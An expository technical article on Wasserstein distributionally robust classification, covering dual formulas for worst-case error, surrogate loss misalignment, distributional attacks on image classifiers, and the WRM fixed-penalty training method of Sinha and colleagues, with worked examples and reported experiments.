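Classification error uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the classifier gets an example wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The worst-case risk is therefore the largest error rate the adversary can cause within the budget. Since this is a probability, it can't be infinite.

Let the transport cost be the p-th power of the distance between inputs, and infinite for any move that changes the label. For a fixed classifier, let dᵢ be the distance from example i to its error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gives a label other than yᵢ. Ties between labels count as errors, so if the classifier's scores are continuous, the error region contains its boundary and moving the example a distance dᵢ is enough to cause an error. If ties counted as correct, the adversary would have to move the example slightly past the boundary,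 but *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* shows that this would not change the worst-case error at a positive budget.

At price λ, an attacker who starts from a correctly classified example has two options worth considering. Staying put gains nothing and costs nothing. Moving to the nearest point of the error region gains 1 and costs λdᵢ^p, and no other destination offers the same gain for less. Hence

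φ_λ(zᵢ) = max(0, 1 − λdᵢ^p).

A misclassified example has dᵢ = 0, and the formula correctly gives 1. The dual theorem then becomes

R(ρ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − λdᵢ^p) ].

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) base their analysis in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* on this formula, which they take from Blanchet and Murthy's theorem. The formula depends on the classifier only through the n distances, so two classifiers with the same distances have the same worst-case error at every budget, however different their scores are elsewhere.

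### Nearest examples first

Let vᵢ be the probability that the adversary places in the error region of example i. The adversary's problem is

maximize Σᵢ vᵢ subject to Σᵢ dᵢ^p vᵢ ≤ ρ and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1/n.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright recognize this as a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces. Each unit of probability moved adds the same amount to the error rate, and only the transport cost differs. The adversary therefore moves the nearest examples first and works outward until the budget runs out. If a plan moved probability from a distant example while a nearer one still had some left, moving it from the nearer one instead would cause the same error at a lower transport cost.

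The budget may run out partway through an example, in which case part of its probability moves and the rest stays. Gao and Kleywegt prove in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that worst-case distributions have this structure for other losses too. If n equally weighted examples have a worst-case distribution, they have one with at most n + 1 points, in which at most one example's probability is split between two destinations. This is because, once each example has two candidate destinations, choosing how to divide the probability is a linear program with a single shared constraint, and such a program has an optimal solution with at most one fractional entry.

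If the adversary could not split an example's mass, the worst-case classification error would fall by less than 1/n, which is negligible in a large sample. Gao and Kleywegt also approximate the problem by replacing each example with K copies of equal weight, each of which must move whole. For the 0-1 loss, this approximation is off by at most 1/(nK).

The multiplier λ on the transport budget determines which examples the adversary moves. By complementary slackness in linear programming, any constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality in an optimal plan. The multiplier on the limit vᵢ ≤ 1/n is φ_λ(zᵢ), which is positive when λdᵢ^p is below 1, so in that case the adversary moves all of the example's mass. If λdᵢ^p is above 1, the penalty for moving the example exceeds the gain in loss, so it stays. Only when λdᵢ^p is exactly 1 can the adversary move part of an example's mass and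 leave the rest.

The optimal dual variable λ is again the slope of worst-case risk as a function of the budget. If the adversary moves only part of example k's probability, a small extra budget h lets it move a further h/d_k^p into the error region. So λ = 1/d_k^p, the reciprocal of the transport cost per unit of probability for example k, the last one the adversary moves.

### Four examples with one budget

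Suppose four correctly classified examples, each with probability ¼, lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from their error regions, with p = 1 and a budget of ρ = 0.1. Moving the example at 0.1 uses ¼ × 0.1 = 0.025 of the budget, and moving the one at 0.2 uses another 0.05. Moving the example at 0.4 would use 0.1, but only 0.025 remains, so the adversary moves a quarter of its probability. The error rate is then ¼ + ¼ + 1/16 = 0.5625.

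The dual gives the same number. At λ = 2.5, the four penalized losses are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.3125, and adding λρ = 0.25 gives 0.5625. Other values of λ give looser bounds, such as 0.625 at λ = 5 and about 0.656 at λ = 1.25.

| Budget ρ | Distance of the example now moving | Price λ | Error rate at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.025 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.025 to 0.075 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
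| 0.075 to 0.175 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.175 to 0.375 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| above 0.375 | none | 0 | 1 |

Fixed-radius adversarial training instead gives every example its own limit of 0.1. Only the example at 0.1 can then reach its error region, so the error rate is 0.25. Both adversaries have an average allowance of 0.1 per example, but the Wasserstein adversary can divide the total unevenly. An allowance of 0.1 is useless for the example at 0.8, so the Wasserstein adversary uses it to help move the examples at 0.2 and 0.4. No single radius reproduces the resulting error rate of 0.5625, because the fixed-radius error rate stays at 0.5 from a radius of 0.2 until it jumps to 0.75 at 0.4.

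When ε = δ, the fixed-radius error is never larger than the worst-case error over the Wasserstein ball. If no example moves farther than ε, the average transport cost is at most ε^p, so the ball contains every distribution the fixed-radius adversary can produce. Testing a classifier with a fixed radius therefore gives a lower bound on its worst-case error over a Wasserstein ball of the same radius. The gap narrows as p grows, because a move longer than δ uses a larger share of the budget. With p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the budget is 0.01. The adversary moves the example at 0.1 and three quarters of the one at 0.2, for an error rate of 0.4375. For every finite p of 2 or more, the error rate is 0.25 + 0.75/2^p, which approaches the fixed-radius value of 0.25 as p grows.

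### Margins and the average of the smallest distances

At the smallest budgets, the adversary only needs to move the correctly classified example nearest the decision boundary. Its distance from the boundary, η, is the classifier's margin when misclassified examples are ignored. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, with p = 1 and n equally weighted examples, the worst-case error is the ordinary training error plus ρ/η as long as the budget ρ is at most η/n. In the top row of the table, η = 0.1, so the error rises with a slope of 10.

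Among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, let η* be the largest margin. For any positive budget below η*/n, a classifier minimizes the worst-case error exactly when it has the fewest training errors and the margin η*. With so small a budget, the adversary can add less than 1/n to such a classifier's error, so a wider margin can never make up for one more mistake.

Fixed-radius training has no such guarantee. On separable data (data that some classifier in the family gets entirely right), every classifier whose margin exceeds ε has a fixed-radius error of zero, so the margin that training reaches depends on the algorithm. But the Wasserstein guarantee is narrow, since with 10,000 examples it applies only to budgets below one ten-thousandth of the margin.

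Margins don't matter, by contrast, when the adversary can only reweight examples. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite a result by Hu and colleagues that robust classification over a φ-divergence ball (Kullback–Leibler, for example) gives the same classifiers as minimizing ordinary error. Such an adversary can raise the error only by putting more weight on examples that are already misclassified, so the distances of the other examples from the decision boundary have no effect.

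For larger budgets, the relevant quantity is conditional value-at-risk, a measure that finance uses for the average of the worst outcomes. Here it is the average distance over the share α of probability that lies nearest to the error regions:

CVaR_α(d) = sup over t > 0 of [ t + (1/α) E[min(0, d − t)] ].

Multiplying this average by α gives the transport cost of moving the whole share into error. The worst-case error is therefore at most α exactly when α × CVaR_α(d) is at least ρ. In the four-point example, the nearest 0.5625 of probability has an average distance of about 0.178, and their product is the budget of 0.1. The best t is 0.4, which is both the distance at which the adversary stops and 1/λ. Substituting t = 1/λ turns one formula into the other.

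Xie found this equivalence for discrete distributions, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright extend it to arbitrary ones. They also show that a classifier minimizes the worst-case error exactly when it maximizes CVaR_α, where α is the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the family achieves. Training with a small budget therefore concentrates on the few examples closest to the boundary, and takes more examples into account as the budget grows.

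### Linear classifiers and the ramp loss

For a linear classifier, the distances have a formula, and the multiplier disappears from the training problem. Let the classifier predict the sign of wᵀx + b, with labels y = ±1. The distance from a correctly classified example to the boundary is y(wᵀx + b)/‖w‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that measures movement of x. (The dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself.) Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no prediction, so we can choose the scale at which ‖w‖_* = λ. Then λdᵢ is simply yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b), or zero if that is negative. For p = 1, minimizing the dual over the classifier and the price together becomes

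minimize over w and b: ρ‖w‖_* + (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)),

where L(r) is 1 for r ≤ 0, 1 − r for r between 0 and 1, and 0 for r ≥ 1. This is the ramp loss. In this case an ordinary regularized training problem is exactly the Wasserstein dual, with the budget as the regularization weight and the length of w as the price.

The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − r), which agrees with the ramp loss for positive r but keeps growing when r is negative. The ramp loss stops at 1 because the adversary gains nothing by moving an example that is already misclassified. Mislabelled points far on the wrong side therefore do not influence the solution. However, capping the loss makes the objective non-convex. A mixed-integer solver can find the global minimum for modest sample sizes. Otherwise, Ho-Nguyen and Wright smooth the loss and use standard descent methods.

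They tested this on synthetic data from three distributions, two Gaussian and one Laplace, with labels given by the sign of one coordinate. On clean data, descent from 20 random starting points reached the same solution in all ten trials once the training set had 800 to 1,600 examples in 5 dimensions, or 6,400 to 12,800 in 40 dimensions. They also prove that the global minimizer is the only stationary point, but only for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

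In another test, with 10,000 training points in 10 dimensions, Ho-Nguyen and Wright flipped the labels of roughly 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the points and pushed those points farther from the boundary. The test error of the hinge-loss classifier rose sharply, while that of the ramp-loss classifier was much more stable. The ramp-loss classifier also had the higher CVaR curve throughout. This contamination is close to the worst possible for the hinge loss, and the experiment tests resistance to bad labels more than to attacks on inputs. Ho-Nguyen and Wright call their experiments a proof of concept.

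### Why maximizing cross-entropy can miss the worst case

Distances to the error region are hard to compute for a neural network, and the usual attacks instead maximize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy continues to rise after an example is misclassified, whereas the 0-1 loss does not, so an adversary with a pooled budget can use it to move misclassified examples further instead of causing new errors.

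Suppose the four examples above come from a problem with two labels, and the correct label's score exceeds the other's by ten times the distance to the boundary. Past the boundary, the difference is negative and grows in size at the same rate. The plan that maximizes error moves examples only as far as the boundary and raises the average cross-entropy by about 0.28. With the same budget, the adversary could instead take probability 0.001 from the nearest example and move it a distance of 100. This raises the average cross-entropy by about 1.0, but the error rate is only 0.1 per cent. Moving less probability farther brings the cross-entropy closer to its supremum and causes fewer errors. Pixel values are bounded, so images can't be moved this far, but an adversary maximizing cross-entropy still has an incentive to move them past the boundary.

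Problems with more than two labels have this difficulty even at a fixed radius. With ten labels, a correctly classified input whose scores are nearly tied can have a cross-entropy just below log 10, or 2.3, while a misclassified input can have one as low as log 2, or 0.69. The point with the highest cross-entropy within the radius may therefore be classified correctly even when another point within the radius is misclassified. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit this observation about a fixed classifier to Robey and colleagues.

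Their own theorems concern the ranking of classifiers, and they call the disagreement between rankings surrogate loss misalignment. A loss ranks all classifiers by worst-case risk in the same order as classification error, for all finite data sets and radii, only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, logistic loss and hinge loss fail this condition. For such losses, at every positive radius, there is a data set on which a classifier with worst-case error near 1 has a lower worst-case surrogate loss than a classifier with no errors.

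The construction for finite p needs only one example and two labels. One classifier is correct and very confident everywhere except at a single point, where its scores tie. The adversary can move at most, say, 95 per cent of the probability to that point, so the classifier's worst-case error is 0.95 and its worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.66. The other classifier is correct everywhere but only by a tiny margin, so its error is zero but its cross-entropy is about 0.69 at every point, slightly higher than the first classifier's worst case. The theorems allow arbitrary score functions, including ones with isolated errors like this, so they don't establish how often cross-entropy and error rank trained networks differently. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others and point to one of the eight that had both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy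 than the first network at every p they tried. They estimated both quantities using attacks, so the values aren't exact.

### An attack that searches first and allocates afterwards

Le and colleagues propose Wasserstein distributional attacks to target error directly. A search first collects candidate destinations for each example, including its original position. A linear program then divides each example's probability among its candidates to maximize error within the shared budget. For classification error, this is the knapsack problem again, with the distances found by the search in place of the true ones. The resulting distribution satisfies the budget, so its error rate is a lower bound on the worst case.

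Any existing attack can supply candidates, and they also designed a search of their own. For each correctly classified example, it works as follows:

1. Select the few wrong labels with the highest scores.
2. For each of these labels, take gradient steps that raise its score relative to the correct label's, up to a fixed number of steps.
3. At the first misclassified point, halve the interval between it and the previous point repeatedly, to land close to the boundary.
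4. Keep the nearest misclassified point over all the labels tried.

Unlike the earlier fixed-radius attack, which maximizes the loss within a given distance, this attack searches for the shortest distance to an error, which the dual formula requires.

Le and colleagues tested 18 pretrained networks, ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. They measured distance by the largest change in any pixel value and set the Wasserstein radius to 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. They compared their search with two variants of PGD, a minimum-margin attack and a version of PGD for Wasserstein budgets, all inside the same two-stage procedure. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

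| Data set | p | New search | Best of the four other searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 17.97 | 21.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 29.52 | 33.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 2.80 | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 9.08 | 13.53 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 8.84 | 11.42 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 17.71 | 24.49 |

They also compared allocation with the usual practice of sending each example's full probability to the one point an attack returns. For Wasserstein PGD at p = 2, replacing the usual practice with the two-stage procedure lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 46.71 to 31.42 per cent. Some of this gain comes from the two-stage version's larger set of candidates, which included the results of attacks at four times the radius and points refined by halving. In a separate test, the refinement alone lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points at p = 1 and p = 2.

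At p = ∞ the examples share no budget, and the advantage disappears. The same ResNet-18 classifies 84.59 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the new search reduced this to 58.54 per cent. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced it to 55.54 per cent but took 104 minutes, compared with 4 for the new search. With the radius unchanged, the new search reduced accuracy to 25.19 per cent at p = 2 and 12.89 per cent at p = 1. These drops come from the same pooling effect as in the four-point example, here across 10,000 images, and they require some images to change by more than 8/255. The search can take 16 steps of a quarter of the radius, so individual pixels can shift by up to 32/255. The lower accuracies matter only where changes of that size are a realistic threat.

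## A fixed transport penalty: the method of Sinha, Namkoong, Volpi and Duchi

The dual of worst-case risk involves two minimizations, one over the model θ and one over the price λ. Sinha and colleagues dropped the second in a method they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. The trainer picks λ in advance, keeps it fixed, and solves

minimize over θ: F_λ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ_λ(θ; zᵢ),

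where φ_λ is the penalized adversarial loss, now written with its dependence on θ. The method usually goes by WRM, its label in their experiments. Riccardo Volpi joined the three original authors for an expanded version in 2020.

As in the duality proof, a penalty replaces the budget, so the adversary can move probability any distance, provided the extra loss exceeds the penalty. Sinha and colleagues chose this form because they considered the problem with a prescribed budget intractable for deep networks, whereas a large enough penalty makes each attack an easy optimization problem if the loss is smooth.

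### Training at a fixed price

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an example zᵢ.
2. Starting from zᵢ, take gradient ascent steps in z on ℓ(θ; z) − λc(z, zᵢ), with θ fixed. Most of the experiments used 15 steps.
3. At the point this reaches, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, treating the point as a constant.
4. Move θ a short distance against that gradient.

Training with PGD differs only in the second step, where it projects the point back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. WRM instead uses the penalty to keep the point close to the original example. With squared Euclidean cost, the penalty subtracts 2λ(z − zᵢ) from the loss gradient, which pulls the point back more strongly the further it moves. Sinha and colleagues report that WRM training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

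Danskin's theorem, also known as the envelope theorem, shows that step 3 is correct even though the gradient ignores the attacked point's dependence on θ. Changing θ slightly affects φ_λ directly through the loss, and indirectly by shifting the attacked point. At a maximum the penalized loss is flat in z, so a small shift of the attacked point has no first-order effect and only the direct part contributes to the gradient.

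To check this on the quadratic example, let the loss be θz² with θ > 0, with one training example at 1 and cost (z − 1)². For λ > θ, the attacked point is λ/(λ − θ) and the penalized adversarial loss is θλ/(λ − θ). Its derivative in θ is λ²/(λ − θ)², the square of the attacked point, which is also the derivative of θz² with z fixed at that point. If two points tie for the maximum, φ_λ has a kink in θ and the theorem gives only one-sided derivatives, so the method needs the attacked point to be unique.

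### When the attack has only one peak

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data is L-Lipschitz, which means that between any two points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. The loss then never rises far above its linear approximation:

ℓ(θ; z′) ≤ ℓ(θ; z) + ∇ℓ(θ; z)ᵀ(z′ − z) + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

Suppose also that the transport cost is 1-strongly convex in the moved point, so that it bends upward at least this fast:

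c(z′, ẑ) ≥ c(z, ẑ) + ∇c(z, ẑ)ᵀ(z′ − z) + ½‖z′ − z‖².

Both gradients are with respect to z. Multiply the second inequality by λ and subtract it from the first. With g(z) = ℓ(θ; z) − λc(z, ẑ), the result is

g(z′) ≤ g(z) + ∇g(z)ᵀ(z′ − z) − ((λ − L)/2)‖z′ − z‖².

If λ exceeds L, the penalty curves g downward more than the loss can curve it upward. So g is strongly concave, meaning it lies below each of its tangent planes by at least a quadratic amount.

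For squared Euclidean distance, the coefficient ½ in the second inequality becomes 1, so the condition relaxes to λ > L/2. In the z² example L is 2, so the condition is λ > 1, the threshold found earlier by direct calculation. Sinha and colleagues state the general condition with L, but their main experiments use squared Euclidean distance, for which half that penalty is enough.

A strongly concave function has at most one stationary point, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. It also converges quickly. With squared Euclidean cost and λ = L, the best constant step size at least halves the distance to the maximum at every step, so fifteen steps reduce it by a factor of about 33,000 or more.

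The maximizer also moves smoothly as θ changes, which makes F_λ smooth in θ and allows a convergence proof for the whole training procedure. Let τ be the amount by which each attack may fall short of the maximum, and σ² a bound on the variance of the stochastic gradients. Let Δ be a bound on how far F_λ can fall from its starting value, and K the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. Let M measure how fast the loss gradient in θ changes when the data point moves. With a suitable constant step size and T large enough, the version of 2020 gives

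(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇F_λ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(KΔ/T) + 4M²τ/(λ − L).

The first term shrinks at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex objective. The second does not depend on T, so inaccurate attacks leave an error that longer training can't remove. Both terms grow without bound as λ approaches L, because K also contains a multiple of 1/(λ − L). The theorem guarantees points where the objective is nearly flat, which need not be global minima. If the loss is also convex in θ, the procedure approaches the global minimum at rate 1/√T.

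### Why ReLU networks fall outside the condition

The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, a) for an input a. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network's loss generally has no finite Lipschitz constant L, and no transport penalty is large enough for the argument to apply.

Gradient ascent can miss the maximum even in one dimension. Suppose the loss is max(0, z), the cost is squared distance, λ = 10, and the example is at −0.01. The gradient there is zero, so gradient ascent leaves the example where it is. But moving it to 0.04 would give a loss of 0.04 for a penalty of 0.025, a net gain of 0.015. For any positive λ, the same happens to every example less than 1/(4λ) below the kink at zero. Increasing λ narrows this band but never removes it.

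Sinha and colleagues also prove that, for some choice of weights, finding the worst perturbation within a box for a ReLU network is NP-hard, a result they credit essentially to Katz and colleagues. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can therefore solve this problem for every ReLU network. The proof does not cover the version with a penalty in place of the box, and its weights need not resemble those that training produces.

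Their remedy is a smooth activation such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals a for a ≥ 0 and eᵃ − 1 for a < 0. The two pieces meet with the same slope. The loss then has a finite L, but computing it exactly for a deep network is hard, so they derive an upper bound from the weight matrices. Let s_j be the most that the matrix of layer j can stretch a vector, and let a_j = s₁s₂⋯s_j. For K layers with ELU activations and the cross-entropy loss, L is at most

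√2 · a_K(a₁ + … + a_K) + a_K².

If every layer can double the length of a vector, the bound is about 50 for two layers and about 3,800 for five. The products are computed as if every layer stretched the same direction as much as it can, which is rarely true, so the bound can far exceed the real L. Sinha and colleagues write that such bounds may be "prohibitively loose for deep architectures".

### Fixing the price is not fixing the budget

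Besides the minimization over λ, WRM leaves out the first term of the dual objective, λρ + F_λ(θ). Dropping that term makes no difference to training, since it does not depend on θ when λ and ρ are constants. With λ fixed, the budget is a by-product of training: it is the average transport cost of the attacks,

ρ̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(zᵢ*, zᵢ),

where zᵢ* is the attacked version of zᵢ. This achieved budget changes with the model. In the example with loss θz², it is (θ/(λ − θ))². At λ = 3 it is 0.04 for θ = 0.5, 0.25 for θ = 1, and 4 for θ = 2. The same price therefore corresponds to budgets that differ by a factor of 100, and during training the ambiguity set changes size at every update.

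This can also change which model is selected. Suppose there are only two models and one training example, at z = 1. Model A has loss z², and model B has a loss of 2 everywhere. At λ = 2.5 the WRM objective is 1.67 for A and 2 for B, so WRM selects A. The attack on A has a transport cost of 0.44. With the budget fixed at that value, the worst-case risk is 2.78 for A and 2 for B, so training would select B. If the budget is always set to the transport cost of the attack on A, the two methods disagree for every λ between 2 and about 3.4, because WRM subtracts a penalty from A's loss under attack, while B is not perturbed and has no penalty to subtract.

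Such a mismatch cannot occur when the loss is convex in θ and the attacks are unique. The function λρ + F_λ(θ) is then jointly convex in θ and λ, because φ_λ is a supremum of functions that are convex in θ and linear in λ. At a WRM solution its slope in θ is zero, since θ minimizes F_λ. Its slope in λ is ρ minus the achieved budget, which is also zero if ρ is set to that budget. A jointly convex function with zero slope in every direction is at its global minimum, so the WRM solution also minimizes the worst-case risk at its own achieved budget, although the trainer does not know that budget beforehand. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang, 2018) uses this kind of joint convexity and keeps λ as a variable for convex losses of a linear score. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so fixing λ can give a different model from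 fixing ρ.

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, use the same robust surrogate but keep the minimization over the multiplier, so they set the radius in advance and can compare models at equal adversarial power. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) instead uses a penalty, for problems where deploying a model changes the data it will receive. The penalty λ(θ) varies with the model, and a larger value generally means a smaller ambiguity set.

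### An upper bound at every budget

Although WRM does not minimize worst-case risk at a chosen budget, it does produce a bound on it. By weak duality, for every ρ,

R(ρ) ≤ λρ + F_λ(θ).

As ρ varies, the right side is a straight line of slope λ that touches the graph of R at the achieved budget ρ̂(θ). This is because F_λ(θ) is the average loss at the attacked points minus λρ̂(θ), so the bound at ρ̂(θ) equals that average loss. The attacked points form a distribution with a transport cost of at most ρ̂(θ), so the worst-case risk at that budget is at least their average loss. The bound and the worst-case risk are therefore equal at ρ̂(θ).

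In the z² example, the attack at λ = 3 moves the data point by 0.5, so the achieved budget is 0.25 and the bound is 1.5 + 3ρ.

| Budget ρ | WRM bound, 1.5 + 3ρ | Exact worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 301.5 | 121 |

The bound requires each attack to find the true maximum. An attack that stops early gives a value of φ_λ that is too low, so the computed bound may lie below the worst-case risk. Strong concavity limits this error. By the derivation above, the shortfall at any point is at most the squared length of the gradient of g there divided by 2(λ − L). Without strong concavity, a small gradient might only mean that the attack has found a local maximum below the global one.

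So far the ball is centred on the training data. Sinha and colleagues extend the bound to the unknown distribution P₀ that generated them. Suppose the loss is bounded. Then for any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the training set, every model in the family satisfies

sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : OT_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ λρ + F_λ(θ) + eₙ(t).

The first term charges for the budget at price λ, and the second is the training objective. The third, eₙ(t), allows for the difference between a sample and the population, and grows with the complexity of the model family. For d parameters in a bounded set and a loss that is Lipschitz in θ, it is

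eₙ(t) = b₁√(dA/n) + b₂A√(t/n),

where b₁ and b₂ are numerical constants. A is the loss's Lipschitz constant in θ times the diameter of the parameter set, plus a bound on the loss of one reference model. The certificate is uniform over the family, so it covers the trained model even though training used the same data. A related theorem shows that the achieved budget on the training set is close to its population counterpart, with an error of order √(d/n).

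The certificate gives very little information about a large network. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 4 before the constants are included. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use and offer a version for a given test set. If F_λ is computed on the test examples, λρ + F_λ(θ) bounds the worst-case risk around those examples with no statistical error term. It also bounds the average loss when each test example can move at a transport cost of up to ρ, so with squared distance it covers fixed-radius attacks with ε = √ρ. Both guarantees apply only to the test set.

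### The experiments of 2017 to 2020

The classification experiments used squared Euclidean distance between inputs and did not let the adversary change labels. The baselines were ordinary training and adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack, its iterated form, or PGD, mostly with perturbations limited in Euclidean norm. To make the adversaries comparable, Sinha and colleagues set the radius of the baseline attacks to ε = √ρ̂, using ρ̂ from the trained WRM model. This matches the mean squared displacement, though individual WRM attacks could move an input farther than ε.

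The first data set consisted of synthetic points drawn from a normal distribution in the plane and labelled by whether they lie inside a circle of radius √2, with a band around the circle left empty. About 70 per cent of the points were inside, so more probability could cross the boundary from within, and a good robust boundary should sit towards the outer edge of the band. With λ = 2 and a tiny ELU network, the penalized loss was strongly concave over the training data, and WRM produced a nearly circular boundary, farther out than those from ordinary training and the one-step attack. With ReLUs, WRM also pushed the boundary outward, but left it lopsided.

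Sinha et al. trained a small convolutional ELU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with λ = 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37. The penalized loss was strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images. Every method correctly classified more than 99 per cent of unaltered test images. Under PGD attacks in the Euclidean and largest-coordinate norms, every adversarially trained model had lower error than the ordinarily trained one, and WRM had the lowest. The plotted certificate was close to the estimated worst-case test loss near the achieved budget. But the plots omit eₙ(t), so they support only the bound around a sample, not the population certificate.

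Sinha and colleagues then halved λ on MNIST, which gave the adversary a bigger budget. Strong concavity failed for more than 10 per cent of the training images, and the differences between methods were harder to see. Compared with baselines trained in the largest-coordinate norm with this bigger budget, WRM did better on unaltered images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially those in the baselines' own norm. They also tried WRM with the squared largest-coordinate norm as the transport cost. This penalty does not add curvature in every direction, so the guarantee no longer applies. They replaced gradient ascent with a proximal method, which handles the non-smooth penalty in a separate step, and saw similar trends.

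The 2020 version of the paper added an experiment on the Stanford Dogs data, with 2,000 training images and 120 breeds. The smoothness bound was useless for the full ResNet-50 network, even with smooth activations. Sinha et al. therefore froze the pretrained network, let the adversary perturb its output features, and trained a small ELU classifier on top with λ = 100,000. This was far above the bound on L, 822.5, so the guarantee held. In a second run they trained the whole network on perturbed pixels with λ = 1 and no guarantee, and found WRM competitive with the baselines.

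In the last experiment, a reinforcement learning agent learned to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. During training, an adversary shifted each new state to reduce the immediate reward, subject to a penalty on the size of the shift. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and measured how many steps the agent lasted, averaged over 1,000 trials capped at 400 steps each.

| Test environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
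|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents lasted the full 400 steps when the change made the task easier. The gains on the harder versions are large, but they are measured only against an agent with no robust training. Sinha and colleagues left out other adversarial methods because the budget changes with the agent's behaviour, so there is no natural ε at which to compare them.

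### A guarantee for a weak adversary

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) objects that a strong penalty makes the attack problem more concave only by penalizing substantial perturbations too heavily. Strong concavity lets us bound both the size of the perturbation and the loss it adds. Let G be the length of the loss gradient at a training example. With squared Euclidean cost, the gradient of the penalized loss has length G at the example and is zero at the attacked point. Strong concavity makes this gradient change by at least 2λ − L per unit of distance, so an attack moves the example by at most G/(2λ − L), and φ_λ exceeds the ordinary loss by at most G²/(2(2λ − L)).

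In the first Stanford Dogs run, 2λ − L was about 199,000, and each feature ranged from 0 to 1. Even if the gradient had length 10, the attack could move the features by at most 0.00005 in total. This could raise the objective by at most 0.00025, compared with a cross-entropy of about 4.8 for random guessing among 120 breeds. WRM was therefore probably almost the same as ordinary training in this run, which was the experiment on natural images where the theory applied in full.

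The attack problem can be strongly concave even when the adversary's budget is large. For the z² loss, it is strongly concave at every budget, because the optimal λ is always above 1. That loss has the same curvature everywhere. A neural network's loss may curve sharply in only a few places, but L must be large enough to cover the sharpest. The MNIST run therefore used a lower λ, with a count of the images for which concavity held. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately from the matrix of second derivatives at each training example, but that matrix describes the loss only at the example itself, so the check may miss curvature farther along the attack's path.

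Sinha and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness, warn that a λ above their bound may give little protection in practice, and describe WRM with a large adversarial budget as "another heuristic". When λ is small, the dual still requires solving the penalized problem, but gradient ascent may no longer solve it.

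## A fixed perturbation radius: standard adversarial training as an ∞-Wasserstein problem

Standard adversarial training has no transport price, only the perturbation radius ε. For a fixed model with loss f(z) at the point z, the objective is the fixed-radius adversarial risk

A(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ sup { f(z) : d(z, zᵢ) ≤ ε }.

Here d is a distance between data points that is infinite when their labels differ. Let R_∞(ε) be the worst-case risk over all distributions P with W_∞(P, P̂) ≤ ε, and let R_p(δ) be the worst-case risk over the W_p ball of radius δ. For every finite training set, A(ε) = R_∞(ε). Many papers state this equality, and some conclude that adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimization. The usual short proof skips a step that can fail for other reference distributions.

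### Proving the two inequalities

To show that A(ε) is at most R_∞(ε), we move each example zᵢ to the point within ε of it that has the highest loss. If no point attains the supremum, we choose one whose loss is within some small η of it. The moved examples form a distribution P. Pairing each example with its moved copy gives a coupling that moves no probability farther than ε, so P lies in the ∞-Wasserstein ball. The expected loss under P is at least A(ε) − η. Since η can be as small as desired, R_∞(ε) is at least A(ε).

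For the other direction, take any P in the ball, and suppose that some coupling of P̂ and P moves nothing farther than ε. Condition this coupling on its first coordinate. The result is a distribution Qᵢ for each example, which describes where the probability of zᵢ goes. All of Qᵢ lies within ε of zᵢ, so the average of f under Qᵢ is at most the largest loss within ε of zᵢ. Averaging over the examples gives

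E_P[f(Z)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E_{Qᵢ}[f(Z)] ≤ A(ε).

An adversary with a shared budget sometimes has to split an example's probability to use up the budget exactly. When each example has its own limit, the adversary gains nothing by splitting.

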